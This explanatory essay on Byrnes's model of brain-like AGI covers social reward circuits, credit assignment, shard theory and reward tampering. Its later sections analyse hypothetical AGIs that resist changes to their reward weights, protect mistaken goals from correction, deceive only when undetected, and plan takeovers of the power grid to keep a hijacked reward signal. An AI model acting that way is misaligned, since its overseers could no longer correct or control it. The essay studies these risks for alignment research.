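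Under the formula, her choice depends on which audience she imagines. If she pictures colleagues who believe the proof is hers, with f = 0.8, a = 0.9 and q = 0.9, the reward is about 0.65. If she pictures the same colleagues knowing the truth, q might be −0.9 and the reward about −0.65, even if nothing outside her head has changed.

The formula fits either decision, so the case tests the theory only if we can tell which audience she imagines without relying on her decision. We might infer this from local custom. Politicians accept applause for speeches that other people wrote, and audiences rarely mind. If mathematicians felt the same way about proofs, Byrnes's account implies that she would happily take the credit, because even colleagues who knew she hadn't found the proof would approve. If she still refused, that would suggest that she cared about finding the proof herself, regardless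 of what anyone thought.

### Evidence that non-material things engage reward circuits

In 2009, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let thirsty monkeys choose between two coloured targets. Either choice led a few seconds later to a large or a small drink of water, with equal probability. One target was followed by a symbol that showed which drink was coming, and the other by a random symbol. The monkeys soon chose the informative target nearly every time, although it did not get them more water. Dopamine neurons that responded to cues for water also fired more for the informative target.

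An ordinary forecast of water cannot explain this difference. If the large drink is worth 1 and the small one 0, both targets have a value of 0.5 and should produce the same prediction error. In 2011, the same two researchers found that neurons in the lateral habenula, which suppresses dopamine neurons, also signal errors in predicting information. According to the review *To know or not to know?* (2024), later studies indicate that human dopamine neurons encode the value of information too, and that people and monkeys want information more when they are more uncertain.

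Information may be a reward in itself, like the curiosity reward that engineers give to machines, or the monkeys may have enjoyed looking forward to a large drink. *The value of what's to come* (2020) tested a model based on anticipation by scanning people's brains. In the model, waiting for something good has its own value, separate from the expected value of the good thing. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed this pleasure of anticipation during the wait. When a cue gave advance information, activity in the dopamine regions of the midbrain matched the change in expected anticipation and reward.

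This is closer to Byrnes's idea than most findings about dopamine, because a forecast alone would produce the pleasure of anticipation. However, the scans do not measure dopamine directly, and the signal that followed anticipation was in the cortex, where Byrnes does not place the reward calculation. Neither experiment involved other people's feelings or shows a fixed circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem turning forecasts into reward.

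The review *Seeking motivation and reward* defines a reward as anything that starts and reinforces approach, which includes novel sights as well as food. The monkeys' choices are enough to make information a reward by that definition, so calling it a reward does not show which part of the brain evaluates it.

Experiments on helping are more relevant to the social rule. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* cites one in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and another in which rats freed only those trapped rats they were friendly towards. The effect of friendship resembles that of f in the formula. But Byrnes admits that neither result requires his circuit, because rats might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He also found no evidence either way on whether rats plan to harm rats they hate, as they might if f could be negative.

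### Rival explanations

A simpler explanation is that approval acquires value the way money does. A parent's smile comes with food and comfort, so the child learns to value smiles, then praise, and eventually the thought of deserving praise. A study described by the University of Southern California's Dornsife college shows that people can learn to care about someone in a similar way. When another person's joy was linked to rewards for the participants, they came to care more about that person, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped.

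In 2023, Beren Millidge argued that empathy needs no special evolved mechanism, because a brain that learns which of its own situations are rewarding will naturally respond to other people's situations as if they were its own. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the two kinds of situation are not very similar, and that people easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. Watching a friend eat does not relieve hunger, so even if the brain at first values watching because it resembles eating, that value should fade with experience.

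That is a good argument against purely accidental empathy, but a weaker one against learned approval. Other people's good opinion continues to bring adults jobs, friends and partners, so its value need not fade. Learned approval does not easily explain shame about acts that nobody sees. If a person can tell secret acts from public ones and is never punished for the secret ones, that shame should gradually disappear.

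In *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019), Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield suggest instead that the brain tracks its present and desired states in many respects, and that an outcome is valuable because it moves the brain closer to a goal. The idea resembles Keramati and Gutkin's rule for hunger, applied to goals of every kind. If one of a runner's goals is to be an honest runner, taking a short cut moves her away from it even if she never thinks of her coach. This view can explain why people care about almost anything, from chess ratings to stamp collections, but it also has to explain where the goals come from and why people don't choose ones they have already reached.

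According to Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the brain creates emotions by using concepts learned from experience and culture to interpret sensations from the body, and has no dedicated circuit for each emotion. On this view, the runner feels shame because her brain interprets an unpleasant, tense state using the concept of shame. As evidence, Barrett points out that the bodily and neural responses called "shame" or "fear" vary a great deal between occasions.

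Byrnes partly agrees, since he warns that innate signals never match emotion words perfectly. His theory needs an innate rule that makes certain thoughts unpleasant, but not an innate emotion of shame. Barrett can explain the unpleasantness without a social rule, because she holds that the brain prepares the body for whatever it predicts. If the runner's brain prepares her for a confrontation, the preparation itself may feel bad.

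Norm researchers have a related disagreement. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a view in which people have psychological mechanisms for learning, obeying and enforcing their community's rules. Heyes's *Rethinking Norm Psychology* rejects the claim that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for rules, and argues for a cultural explanation. Byrnes's position is between these two, because his proposed circuit is innate and social but contains nothing about rules.

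The main rivals to Byrnes's account differ over what should change the runner's feelings:

| Account | Why the short cut feels bad | What should change the feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's social rule | She imagines that someone important to her is displeased | A quarrel with that person, at once |
| Learned value | It resembles acts that brought punishment | Many undiscovered short cuts, gradually |
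| Goals that create reward | It takes her further from her own standard | Giving up the standard |
| Constructed emotion | She interprets an unpleasant bodily state as shame | A change in the bodily state or in how she interprets it |

The two accounts differ most in the case of the quarrel. If the runner discovers that her coach has been stealing from the club, f might fall from 0.8 to −0.2. The thought of disappointing him would then bring a reward of −0.2 × 0.7 × (−0.6), or about +0.08, before she had relearned the value of cheating. A stored value for cheating would still be negative that night. But she might imagine her mother instead of the coach, in which case her shame would continue on Byrnes's account too.

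### What experiments on the hypothalamus could decide

Animal experiments can avoid this problem by controlling the relevant cells directly. Byrnes suggests finding an innate detector in the brainstem, such as one for faces, and studying the cells it contacts as candidates for the person signal. These cells should respond to the sight, sound or smell of another animal. After learning, they should also respond to a cue that reminds the animal of an absent companion.

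*An amygdala-to-hypothalamus circuit for social reward* (Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes part of a suitable pathway. It reports that mice will work for contact with another mouse, and that inhibitory cells in the medial amygdala promote this behaviour through fibres to the medial preoptic area. These cells also promote dopamine release in the accumbens. The pathway runs from the Learning Subsystem through the region where Byrnes would look first. However, the other mouse was physically present, and the medial amygdala responds strongly to other animals' smells, so the fibres might carry an innate reaction rather than a learned prediction.

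A stronger test could adapt the salt experiment. Mice would first learn that a sound means a familiar cage-mate is about to receive food. The experimenter would then activate, for the first time, hypothalamic cells that make a mouse hostile, and play the sound with no other mouse present. If the sound raised dopamine before the cells were activated but lowered it on the first trial with them active, an innate rule with a friend or enemy setting would explain the reversal, while a stored value would not. But hostility might reduce the dopamine response to any pleasant cue, so the experiment would need a control sound that predicted food for the mouse itself.

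A planner in the cortex could produce the same reversal if hostility changed its goals. Blocking the fibres from the hypothalamus to the dopamine neurons could show whether the reversal depends on that route, as in the proposed test with an artificially triggered memory of salt.

Even a clear result in mice would leave the explanation of human shame uncertain, because nobody knows whether a mouse can imagine how it looks to another mouse. Byrnes hopes a complete map of the connections in a human brain will help, and thinks researchers could produce one before AGI with enough funding. The map could show whether people have matching cells and whether learned predictors connect to them, but researchers would still need to record those cells' activity to find out what they respond to.

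## How learned concepts become goals

The runner who took a short cut wants her coach's good opinion, although no innate circuit represents him. Byrnes's explanation is that her cortex has learned a concept of the coach, and her Thought Assessors have learned to respond to that concept. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to acquire goals in the same way. Programmers would write its fixed circuits, but its goals would depend on which concepts it formed and which of them were active when those circuits produced a reward signal.

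### Wanting requires a concept

Suppose a woman has never heard or imagined a pattern of sounds that would delight her. Hearing it for the first time could produce reward. Before then, Byrnes argues, she can't like the pattern or plan to hear it, because valence applies to thoughts and none of her thoughts include it.

One of Byrnes's readers objected that someone who loves two kinds of cat would enjoy a third, and so in a sense already likes it. Byrnes answered that she would like it if she thought of it, which is different from liking it already. Few people would say they liked their boyfriend a year before they knew he existed. The difference affects behaviour because someone who would enjoy a thing but has never thought of it won't plan to get it. An AGI could therefore acquire a new goal just by learning of something similar to what it already values, and its earlier behaviour might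 give no warning.

A thought also includes only part of a situation, so the same future can attract or repel depending on how the agent describes it. Byrnes imagines a prize-winner who can have five lovely plates (A), five lovely plates and ten ugly ones (B), or five passable plates (C). Offered A or B, she thinks about how much she is getting and takes B. Offered B or C, she thinks about how the set looks and takes C. Offered C or A, she again thinks about looks and takes A, which makes her preferences circular.

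The circle appears because one choice brings quantity to mind and the other two bring looks to mind. Ranking by looks alone is consistent, and so is ranking by the number of plates. For example, with invented looks scores of 10 for a lovely plate, 6 for a passable one and 1 for an ugly one, the average is 10 for A, 6 for C and 4 for B.

A reader objected that B must be better than C, since the winner could throw the ugly plates away. Byrnes replied that this might not occur to her if all fifteen plates had the same design and most were chipped. He knows of no experiment with exactly these options. He expects intelligent machines to have circular preferences too, and to remove the ones they notice, because an agent with conflicting desires can usually satisfy all of them better by resolving the conflict.

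### Which thought gets the credit

Concepts acquire valence through credit assignment. Byrnes proposes that, as a first approximation, the credit goes to whatever thought is active when the reward signal arrives. When a woman wins a prize, for example, her brain might credit her hard work or her lucky underwear, depending on which she is thinking about.

This follows from the way the assessors learn. In a simplified version, let xᵢ be 1 if concept i is active and 0 if it is not, and let wᵢ be the strength of its link to one assessor. The forecast is the sum over the active concepts:

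F = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

When the fixed circuits override the forecast with a value R, each link changes by the earlier learning rule:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α(R − F)xᵢ

An inactive concept has xᵢ = 0, so its link stays the same, while an active one gets credit whether or not it had anything to do with the outcome. In an example from *The technical alignment problem*, Tessa punches someone in the stomach. If the victim mistakes her for her identical twin Jessa, then Jessa will make the victim nervous in future.

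An assessor can learn only from the signals it receives. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes an electric shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes vomiting, but they don't easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the nausea assessor may receive taste signals from the insular cortex but no sights or sounds, while the freezing assessor receives sights and sounds but no tastes. Such limits speed up learning by ruling out unlikely causes. They can also make an assessor less accurate, though Byrnes points out that the most accurate assessor isn't necessarily the best one for the whole brain.

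Attention also has to move to the cause of the signal before the assessors learn, as it did when a spider interrupted a daydream. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly gets this timing right, though the assessors may also learn a weak association between the signal and the earlier thought.

Bad food usually takes hours to cause nausea, and by then the eater is thinking about something else. In 2015, Adaikkan and Rosenblum described a molecular mechanism that marks taste neurons in the insular cortex for several hours after they fire. Nausea could then change the connections from the marked neurons, whatever the person is thinking about. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a mark an eligibility trace. It would explain why Anthony Dickinson's brain linked watermelon to an illness that the wine probably caused, since the neurons for both tastes would have been marked.

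The rule also accounts for blocking, in which a rat that already expects food when it sees a light learns little about a sound added to the light. Once F equals R, the error is zero and no link changes. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". The first concept that predicts the signal well keeps the credit, and an equally good one that appears later gets none, though a better one can still displace it.

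The rule also implies that hearsay has little effect on motivation. Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is sure it would produce intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him almost indifferent, because reading about the drug has never triggered the reaction his assessors would need to learn from.

de Font Reaulx offers what looks like a counterexample. Someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less without having tasted anything. The slides take this as inference revising a value directly. Byrnes's model can explain it without any change in the links. If "doughnut" has a link of 0.6 and "600 calories" a link of −0.3, adding the second concept to the thought lowers the forecast from 0.6 to 0.3. The two explanations part company once the number has slipped the person's mind. On Byrnes's model the appetite should return, whereas a revised value could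 stay low.

### One reward history, several possible goals

Blocking makes the order of experience matter. Suppose a household robot receives a reward of 1 whenever it tidies a room. In some sessions nobody is home, and in others the owner is there and smiles. The robot has concepts of a tidy room and of the owner's smile, and each concept's link to reward starts at zero. Each kind of session continues until the robot's prediction errors disappear.

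| Order of sessions | Link from "tidy room" | Link from "smile" |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, then with the owner | 1 | 0 |
| With the owner, then alone | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the tidy room already predicts the reward when the owner appears, so the smile gets no credit. In the second row, the two concepts share the credit equally. The later sessions without the owner raise the link from the tidy room to 1 but leave the link from the smile at 0.5, because nobody is there to smile. Both robots have received the same rewards for the same events, but the second one also values smiles for their own sake and might tell jokes instead of cleaning.

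More sessions of both kinds would correct the error. With the owner present, the second robot now expects 1.5 and receives 1, so both links weaken, and after many alternating sessions the link from the smile approaches zero. The order of experience therefore matters most if the robot stops learning, or starts choosing its own experiences, before later sessions reveal the error.

Some ambiguities remain however much an AGI is trained. If programmers punish an AGI for every lie they detect, its rewards are equally consistent with an aversion to lying and an aversion to being caught. These aversions lead to different behaviour only when the AGI thinks of a lie that nobody will detect. A new idea always poses this kind of problem, because the valence assessor can evaluate it only by its resemblance to thoughts that have already been evaluated. Byrnes expects an AGI's learned values to be least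 reliable when it has new ideas, even though those ideas are what would make it valuable.

The right concept may also be missing when the signal arrives. At the start of training, the world-model contains no concepts. An AGI punished for lying before it has a concept of honesty might associate the punishment with a particular questioner or subject instead. If this cruder concept predicted punishment well enough, it would slow the transfer of credit to the concept of honesty once that formed.

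### Concepts that may not refer to anything

Even an AGI that assigned credit sensibly would have different concepts from its makers'. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why this makes human goals hard to give to a machine. He models a person as an ideal reasoner who maximises expected utility, and assumes that utility depends mostly on latent variables, which are things the person infers rather than senses directly. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness rather than the light that reaches their eyes. They can also care about the happiness of ghosts, and if ghosts don't exist, it is unclear what a helpful machine should do about that concern.

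Wentworth argues that people care about how things really are, including things they will never find out. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person gives a low rank to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, but doesn't notice the killings in worlds where no journalist reported them. The AI could conclude that people prefer mass killings to go unreported, because it mistook what affects the person's estimate of utility for utility itself.

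The difficulty remains if people rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of the results. People can't foresee all the effects of an action, and they may have no concept of the action itself, as a medieval farmer had no concept of genetic engineering. If the AI reasons with the person's world-model, it inherits that model's mistakes, but a better model may contain nothing that corresponds to what the person cares about.

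Wentworth thinks the problem may be solvable for some concepts. "Tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps predict what another will be like, so even an alien could discover the pattern. He wants a general way to tell whether a concept refers to something in the world and, if so, to what. Byrnes leaves defining human values to others and concentrates on avoiding catastrophes.

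People can value the real state of the world, as Wentworth claims they do, even if their reward is computed from their own predictions. "My friend is happy" and "someone has tricked me into believing that my friend is happy" are different thoughts, and a person can find the first attractive and the second repellent. She can therefore reject a plan to deceive herself. But if someone else deceives her successfully, her fixed circuits receive the same forecasts as if her friend were happy.

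An agent's concepts can also change after its goals have formed. Byrnes uses the established term "ontological crisis" for a change that rebuilds part of the world-model on a new foundation, such as when a believer who has spent years trying to reach heaven concludes that it doesn't exist. An AGI might begin with the goal of doing what its supervisor wants, then learn enough psychology to see that the supervisor has conflicting wishes that vary with the situation. Its goal might keep the same name, but what the goal required would no longer be clear. Byrnes also imagines an AGI that behaves well for seven years, then reads a philosophy book that persuades it that everything has a mind, and stops valuing human lives more than rocks.

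### Changing the drives of an agent that already has goals

In an agent with several innate drives, designers could change its goals without touching its concepts. Byrnes proposes giving an AGI a separate learned forecast for each drive's contribution to reward, and letting fixed code combine them. With two drives, curiosity and helpfulness, the combination might be a weighted sum:

V = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂

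V₁ and V₂ are the learned forecasts, and the programmers set the weights λ₁ and λ₂. In this invented case, an AGI that works for a client is choosing between two projects:

| Plan | Curiosity forecast | Helpfulness forecast | Value with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Value with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend a month on an odd result | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Finish the analysis the client ordered | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

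Changing the weights reverses the AGI's choice immediately, even though the plans take weeks and the AGI has learned nothing new. An Atari-playing program that stored only total value would have to relearn that value from experience. Byrnes compares this to how a tired or angry person can suddenly lose interest in a lifelong ambition.

The rat experiments only partly support this idea, because a new bodily need immediately changed how the rats responded to a salt lever but not how hard they worked for sugar water. An AGI would need long-range forecasts for each drive, which engineers could build but rats apparently lack. The forecasts would also reflect how the AGI behaved under the old weights, so they could be wrong once its behaviour changed.

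An AGI might try to stop anyone from adjusting the weights. A reader of Byrnes's series pointed out that a video-game player avoids a deadly enemy without ever having lost to it, because the player values winning and can foresee the defeat. An AGI that wanted its odd result could foresee that new weights would end its pursuit of that result. It would have reason to welcome only changes that served its present goals. Byrnes agreed that an AGI with preferences about the future would, other things being equal, want to control the weights itself.

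Ordinary learning poses the same threat to the AGI's goals, because each reward can change what it values. Even if the AGI couldn't edit its own code, it might choose what to think about when a reward arrived, so that the reward was credited to something else. People can do this to a limited extent. Byrnes once cried when his boss shouted at him, despite badly wanting not to, but he thinks a person with enough skill and planning can sometimes learn to like something they hate.

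Byrnes hopes that an AGI could be corrigible, meaning that it would want people to remain able to correct it and switch it off. Early in training it wouldn't have this motive, but it would be too incompetent to resist. Later it could resist, so it would need to have the motive by then, and Byrnes calls the transition between these stages "terrifying".

An AGI that wanted to obey the law would probably also want to keep that desire, since it helps keep the AGI law-abiding. People often wish to lose some of their own desires. Byrnes thinks such wishes almost always involve pride or shame about how others see them, so a machine without that social drive might defend its first goals more consistently than a person would.

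### Turner and shard theory

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) also separates what an agent wants from what rewards it. For example, someone goes out for pizza with friends, thinking the evening will be fun and the restaurant is close. The taste of the pizza triggers reward, which makes those thoughts more likely to guide action next time. This doesn't necessarily make the person care about reward, which would be more likely if they had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be.

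Turner applies this to an AI whose trainer presses a reward button each time the AI puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever processing led the AI to do so. If the AI later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, since pressing it might change the AI so that it no longer tidies up. Turner expects any interest in reward to develop late and stay fairly weak, because the AI learns to deal with rubbish before it learns about reward. He allows that training on many unrelated tasks might strengthen that interest, since the tasks have reward in common.

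In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly from reward without planning ahead. Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion for an agent that does plan. His agent judges a plan by what its assessors have learned so far, even if it knows the plan would bring a different amount of reward. In Turner's examples reward comes from a taste or a button, but on Byrnes's account a thought alone can trigger it, so someone's goals could go on changing while they lay awake in a dark room.

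Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, extends his argument to people. It holds that human values are collections of learned rules of thumb, or "shards", that originally formed in response to simple innate rewards and become active in particular situations. A baby might acquire a shard for obeying authority this way. Pope and Turner compare the goal-seeking of most shards to that of a bacterium or a thermostat, and they don't regard shards as small agents with their own world-models. One critic complained that shard theory is a reframing of how many machine-learning researchers already think about neural networks, rather than a theory.

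Shard theory takes much of its picture of the brain from Byrnes, so the two differ in degree over how much circuitry is innate. One comparison of them claimed that Byrnes treats complex drives such as disgust and awe as innate, while shard theory treats little more than rewards and learning rules that way. Byrnes called this confused. He thinks the disgusted grimace is innate, but the concept of disgust and most of its triggers are learned. He has no firm opinion on obedience to authority. A child could learn from ordinary punishment not to annoy someone who hits, but Byrnes suspects that innate reactions also help people form hierarchies.

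Still, Byrnes gives innate drives a much larger role than shard theory does. His proposed social rule combines several signals and affects reward throughout life. He also agrees with a reader that much of the variation in human personality comes from differences in how strong people's innate drives are, although two people may be equally outgoing for different innate reasons. Shard theory puts more emphasis on each person's history of reinforcement. If shard theory has the emphasis right, two people with the same drives and very different childhoods should differ more in their values than two people with similar childhoods and different drives, whereas the opposite should hold if Byrnes is right.

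A third account, *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), draws on both Byrnes and shard theory but proposes that human values are primarily linguistic concepts. In this account, people learn these concepts mainly from language, and the concepts become tied to behaviour partly through links with simple rewards. Its author warns that many of the details are almost certainly wrong. The account implies that two children with the same drives and rewards could grow up with different values because they had heard different stories.

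These accounts also imply different outcomes if a drug removed an adult's innate drive for approval overnight. Byrnes's model implies that imagining an admiring audience would no longer be rewarding the next morning, but the person's stored valence guess for honesty would take longer to fade. Shard theory suggests the person would keep behaving honestly in familiar situations until new experience weakened the habit. On the linguistic account, the idea of honesty would keep its associations with trust and decency, so the person might still endorse it even after their behaviour changed.

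No such drug exists. The nearest natural case is puberty, which Byrnes regards as a change in the reward function rather than something learned. But sex drive rises over months or years, so a teenager's stored values, habits and vocabulary have time to change with it.

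## What happens when the senses or the reward signal are tampered with

Puberty changes what a teenager finds rewarding without anyone intending it, but an agent that understood its own reward system might change it deliberately. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways of doing so. The agent can alter the reward function itself. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable program could use it to rewrite its own score. The agent can also leave the function alone and give it false information. A self-driving car, for example, might find a fault in its GPS receiver that made it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving. People do something similar when they put on a virtual-reality headset.

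Both count as reward tampering, but exploiting a badly chosen reward does not. A boat-racing program that circles to collect points instead of finishing the race earns reward in a way its makers did not intend, but the scoring still works as they built it.

### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a device that sits between an agent and the world and lets the agent choose its own observations. The world produces an observation oᵉ, the agent supplies a program d, and the agent then receives

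o = d(oᵉ)

At first d passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which agents would reprogram it. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. No real computer could run AIXI, so their results are about what an agent has reason to do.

An agent that seeks reward has an easy choice. Reward is part of its observation and runs from 0 to 1, so it programs the box to report 1 forever. It need not even be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), a generous estimate that assumes perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

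P > 1/(2 − r̄)

With r̄ = 0.5, this happens once it is two-thirds sure.

An agent whose goal is to observe a particular outcome fakes the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal. An agent rewarded for predicting its next observation feeds itself predictable observations. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting reason to fake its observations, because it learns little from ones it made up.

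Ring and Orseau compare the box to a drug. The reward-seeking agent has to falsify only one number and can still see the world clearly, but the goal-seeking and predicting agents have to blind themselves, which makes them more like human drug users. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for AGI. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that their arguments are not complete proofs, and that knowledge-seeking is too specialised for most agents people will want to build. It is also risky, as in Byrnes's example of the AI obsessed with π.

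### Predicting the reward or using it to judge

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, described another remedy in 2017. In his description, the reward calculation is a box attached to the agent. A standard reinforcement learner predicts the box's output and tries to make it as high as possible, so it has a reason to break into the box. Demski's agent instead uses the box, as it is now, to evaluate each future it imagines, and the current box assigns no value to a future in which the agent breaks in.

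Such an agent is called an observation-utility agent, a term from Daniel Dewey's 2011 work. Dewey also described an agent that is unsure which utility function is right. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, this agent considers every possible future history of its actions and observations. It weighs each history by how likely it could make that history, and judges it by the utility functions the agent would consider probable after that history.

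Everitt and colleagues reduce the difference between Demski's agents to one subscript. Let θₜ be the reward function in force at time t, and let k be the present. The standard learner maximises the expected value of

Σₜ R(sₜ; θₜ)

and the other agent maximises the expected value of

Σₜ R(sₜ; θₖ)

The standard learner can raise its total by changing later values of θ, but the other agent cannot, because it judges every future state by its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose this solution, in 2007, for a program that could rewrite any part of itself.

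Their own example is a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks. Visiting the user corrects it. The agent can also change the settings itself by walking over certain squares. The best policy depends on the kind of agent:

| Agent | Treatment of the reward function | What it collects |
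|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Sets both rocks and diamonds to +1 | Both |
| Judges by its present function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and the settings | Rocks |
| Judges by its present function and plans as if it will never change | Neither avoids the user nor touches the settings | Diamonds |
| Tries to learn what the user wants, and trusts the user's correction | Visits the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

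An agent can be unwilling to tamper with its reward and still be a problem. The rock collector, for example, protects a mistaken goal from the person trying to correct it. The agent that ignores future changes avoids this, but only under certain assumptions. One is that its reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Otherwise, an agent that could win people's cooperation by showing them a friendlier reward function would have a reason to install one.

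### Eight exposures to a false display

Byrnes's brain-like AGI resembles Demski's agent, except that experience keeps changing the function it judges by. Suppose real food brings a reward of 8, a fake display of food triggers a signal of 10, and both agents below know these numbers.

An agent that maximises future reward chooses the display at once. The brain-like agent chooses by learned value. Its value for food is already 8, but it has never seen the display, whose value is 0. Knowing about the signal of 10 doesn't change that. Each exposure closes a fifth of the gap between the display's learned value and 10, so after n exposures the value is 10(1 − 0.8ⁿ):

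| Exposures to the display | Learned value of the display | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Food |
| 1 | 2.00 | Food |
| 4 | 5.90 | Food |
| 7 | 7.90 | Food |
| 8 | 8.32 | Display |

The agent would not choose any of the first eight exposures over food. They would have to happen by accident, through exploration, when there was no food, or because someone wanted to change the agent's preferences. The protection is therefore temporary, and anyone who controls the agent's experiences can remove it.

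Byrnes's indifference to cocaine, which he knows only from reading, fits this pattern. His indifference is better evidence than his refusal alone, because someone who planned by predicted future reward should feel strongly tempted and have to weigh the temptation against the harms. Such a person might still refuse if addiction would make their later years miserable.

A planner can also predict how repeated exposure would change it. Many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, and *Reward Function Design* treats this as a case of learned value overriding reward. Some people go further and change the reward itself, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram or someone addicted to opioids takes naltrexone. Most people would call this wise, but a programmer would be alarmed if a machine edited its reward function to match its existing desires.

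### Electrodes in the brain

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner showed that electrical stimulation of the septal area, deep in the forebrain, and of other brain regions acted as positive reinforcement for rats. In the best-known version, a rat presses a lever to send current through a wire in its brain. Rats have pressed the lever repeatedly for as long as 24 hours, without stopping to eat, drink or rest, until they collapsed. Everitt and colleagues add that doctors have seen similar effects in people with electrodes implanted for treatment. The term "wireheading" comes from this research.

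We can't tell from the rats which of the two agents an animal resembles, because they discovered the current by pressing. An agent that maximised predicted reward and one that followed learned value would both have needed those first presses to learn about it. Telling the two apart requires an animal that knows about the wire before feeling the current, which is possible in people but hard to arrange in rats.

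It is also unclear what the current replaced. If it acted like a large reward, the lever's learned value would rise towards that reward and stop, as the display's value stops at 10. But the current might instead produce the prediction error directly. If every press creates an error of 2, however well the rat expects it, and the learning rate is 0.2, the lever's value rises by 0.4 each time. It passes the value of food after 21 presses and never levels off. This could explain why a hungry rat ignores food, even if the current feels no better than eating. The pressing shows that the rats wanted the stimulation, which on Byrnes's account is separate from enjoying it.

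In the earlier notation, r = f(p, b), the wire sets r directly and bypasses f. This works even if the learned forecast p is correct and the innate circuits read the body accurately, so a reward that depends on thoughts is no harder to overwrite than any other.

### Weak and strong wireheading

Byrnes distinguishes between weak and strong wireheading drives. An agent with the weak drive wants more reward if nothing else is at stake, while an agent with the strong drive would do anything to get it. He roughly equates the wireheading drive in people with the wish to feel good, and thinks nearly everyone has the weak form and hardly anyone has the strong one.

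An agent pursues reward as a goal only if it has learned to value the concept of reward, as with any other goal. Byrnes considers it trivially easy to avoid a strong drive for reward, because the agent only needs to have learned at least once that something else is good too, but much harder to avoid a weak one. The idea "I am getting reward" fits perfectly every time reward arrives, so a liking for reward itself is consistent with any training history. He can imagine engineers finding the concept inside the machine and disconnecting it from the assessors, but he has no worked-out method.

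The display example shows that having only a weak drive may offer little protection. After eight exposures, the agent still values food at 8, so its drive is weak. It would give up the display for two meals, worth 16 together, but it chooses the display over one meal. If no alternative is ever worth more than the false signal, a weak drive and a strong one lead to the same choices. Byrnes also allows that an agent with a weak drive might modify itself to have a strong one.

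### Why a contented machine could be dangerous

Byrnes partly accepts an analogy between a machine that has seized its own reward signal and a person on an intense drug high, who is rarely plotting anything. The analogy suggests that the machine might be useless but harmless. He agrees that if valence is stuck at a high setting, the agent cannot think coherently, because every thought seems excellent and it cannot reject bad plans.

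The danger comes earlier, while the machine is deciding how to get the signal and keep it. It may predict that its owners will notice, switch it off and repair the fault. It would then do better to take control of its surroundings or the power grid first, or to build another AI to guard it.

Whether such a plan appeals to a machine depends on how much it discounts future reward, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the false display gives a reward of 10 a day, and the machine expects its owners to disconnect it after five days, for a total of 50. It could instead spend ten days without reward preparing a takeover that has one chance in ten of securing the display for 1,000 days, for an expected total of 0.1 × 1,000 × 10 = 1,000. But if the machine values reward a tenth less for each day of delay, the five days are worth about 41 and the takeover only about 3.5, so an impatient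 machine would enjoy the display until its owners disconnected it. Byrnes doubts that developers will settle for impatient machines, because an AI has to care about results weeks or months away to accomplish much.

Ring and Orseau reached a related conclusion by letting the environment rewrite an agent's code. In a simplified case, the code can change only into that of a simpleton that always sets its own reward to 0. A reward-seeking agent with the delusion box gets full reward as long as its code remains intact, so with full knowledge of its environment it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can still see threats coming because it has falsified only its reward. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent with some other goal might look for a safe place to use the box, and might get one by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

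### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

If today's reward function takes sensor readings as its input, using it to judge the future will still give a high score to a future full of false readings. Ring and Orseau note that even Schmidhuber's self-rewriting program would use the delusion box.

Hibbard proposes computing reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. In another of Everitt and colleagues' grids, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens. A reward that counts the diamonds in view also counts the pictures. A reward based on the agent's beliefs does not count them if the agent remembers sticking them there, because it then does not believe it has found any diamonds.

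This is close to Byrnes's prediction-based reward, and it offers some protection against the false display. Suppose the reward is 8q, where q is the agent's confidence that real food is present. If the agent knows the display is fake, q might be 0.05 and the reward 0.4. If someone then hypnotised the agent into forgetting that the display is fake, q would rise to 0.95 and the reward to 7.6, almost as much as for a real meal. An agent that maximised future reward would find this attractive, but one that judged the hypnotised future by what it knows now would still put q at 0.05 and reject the plan.

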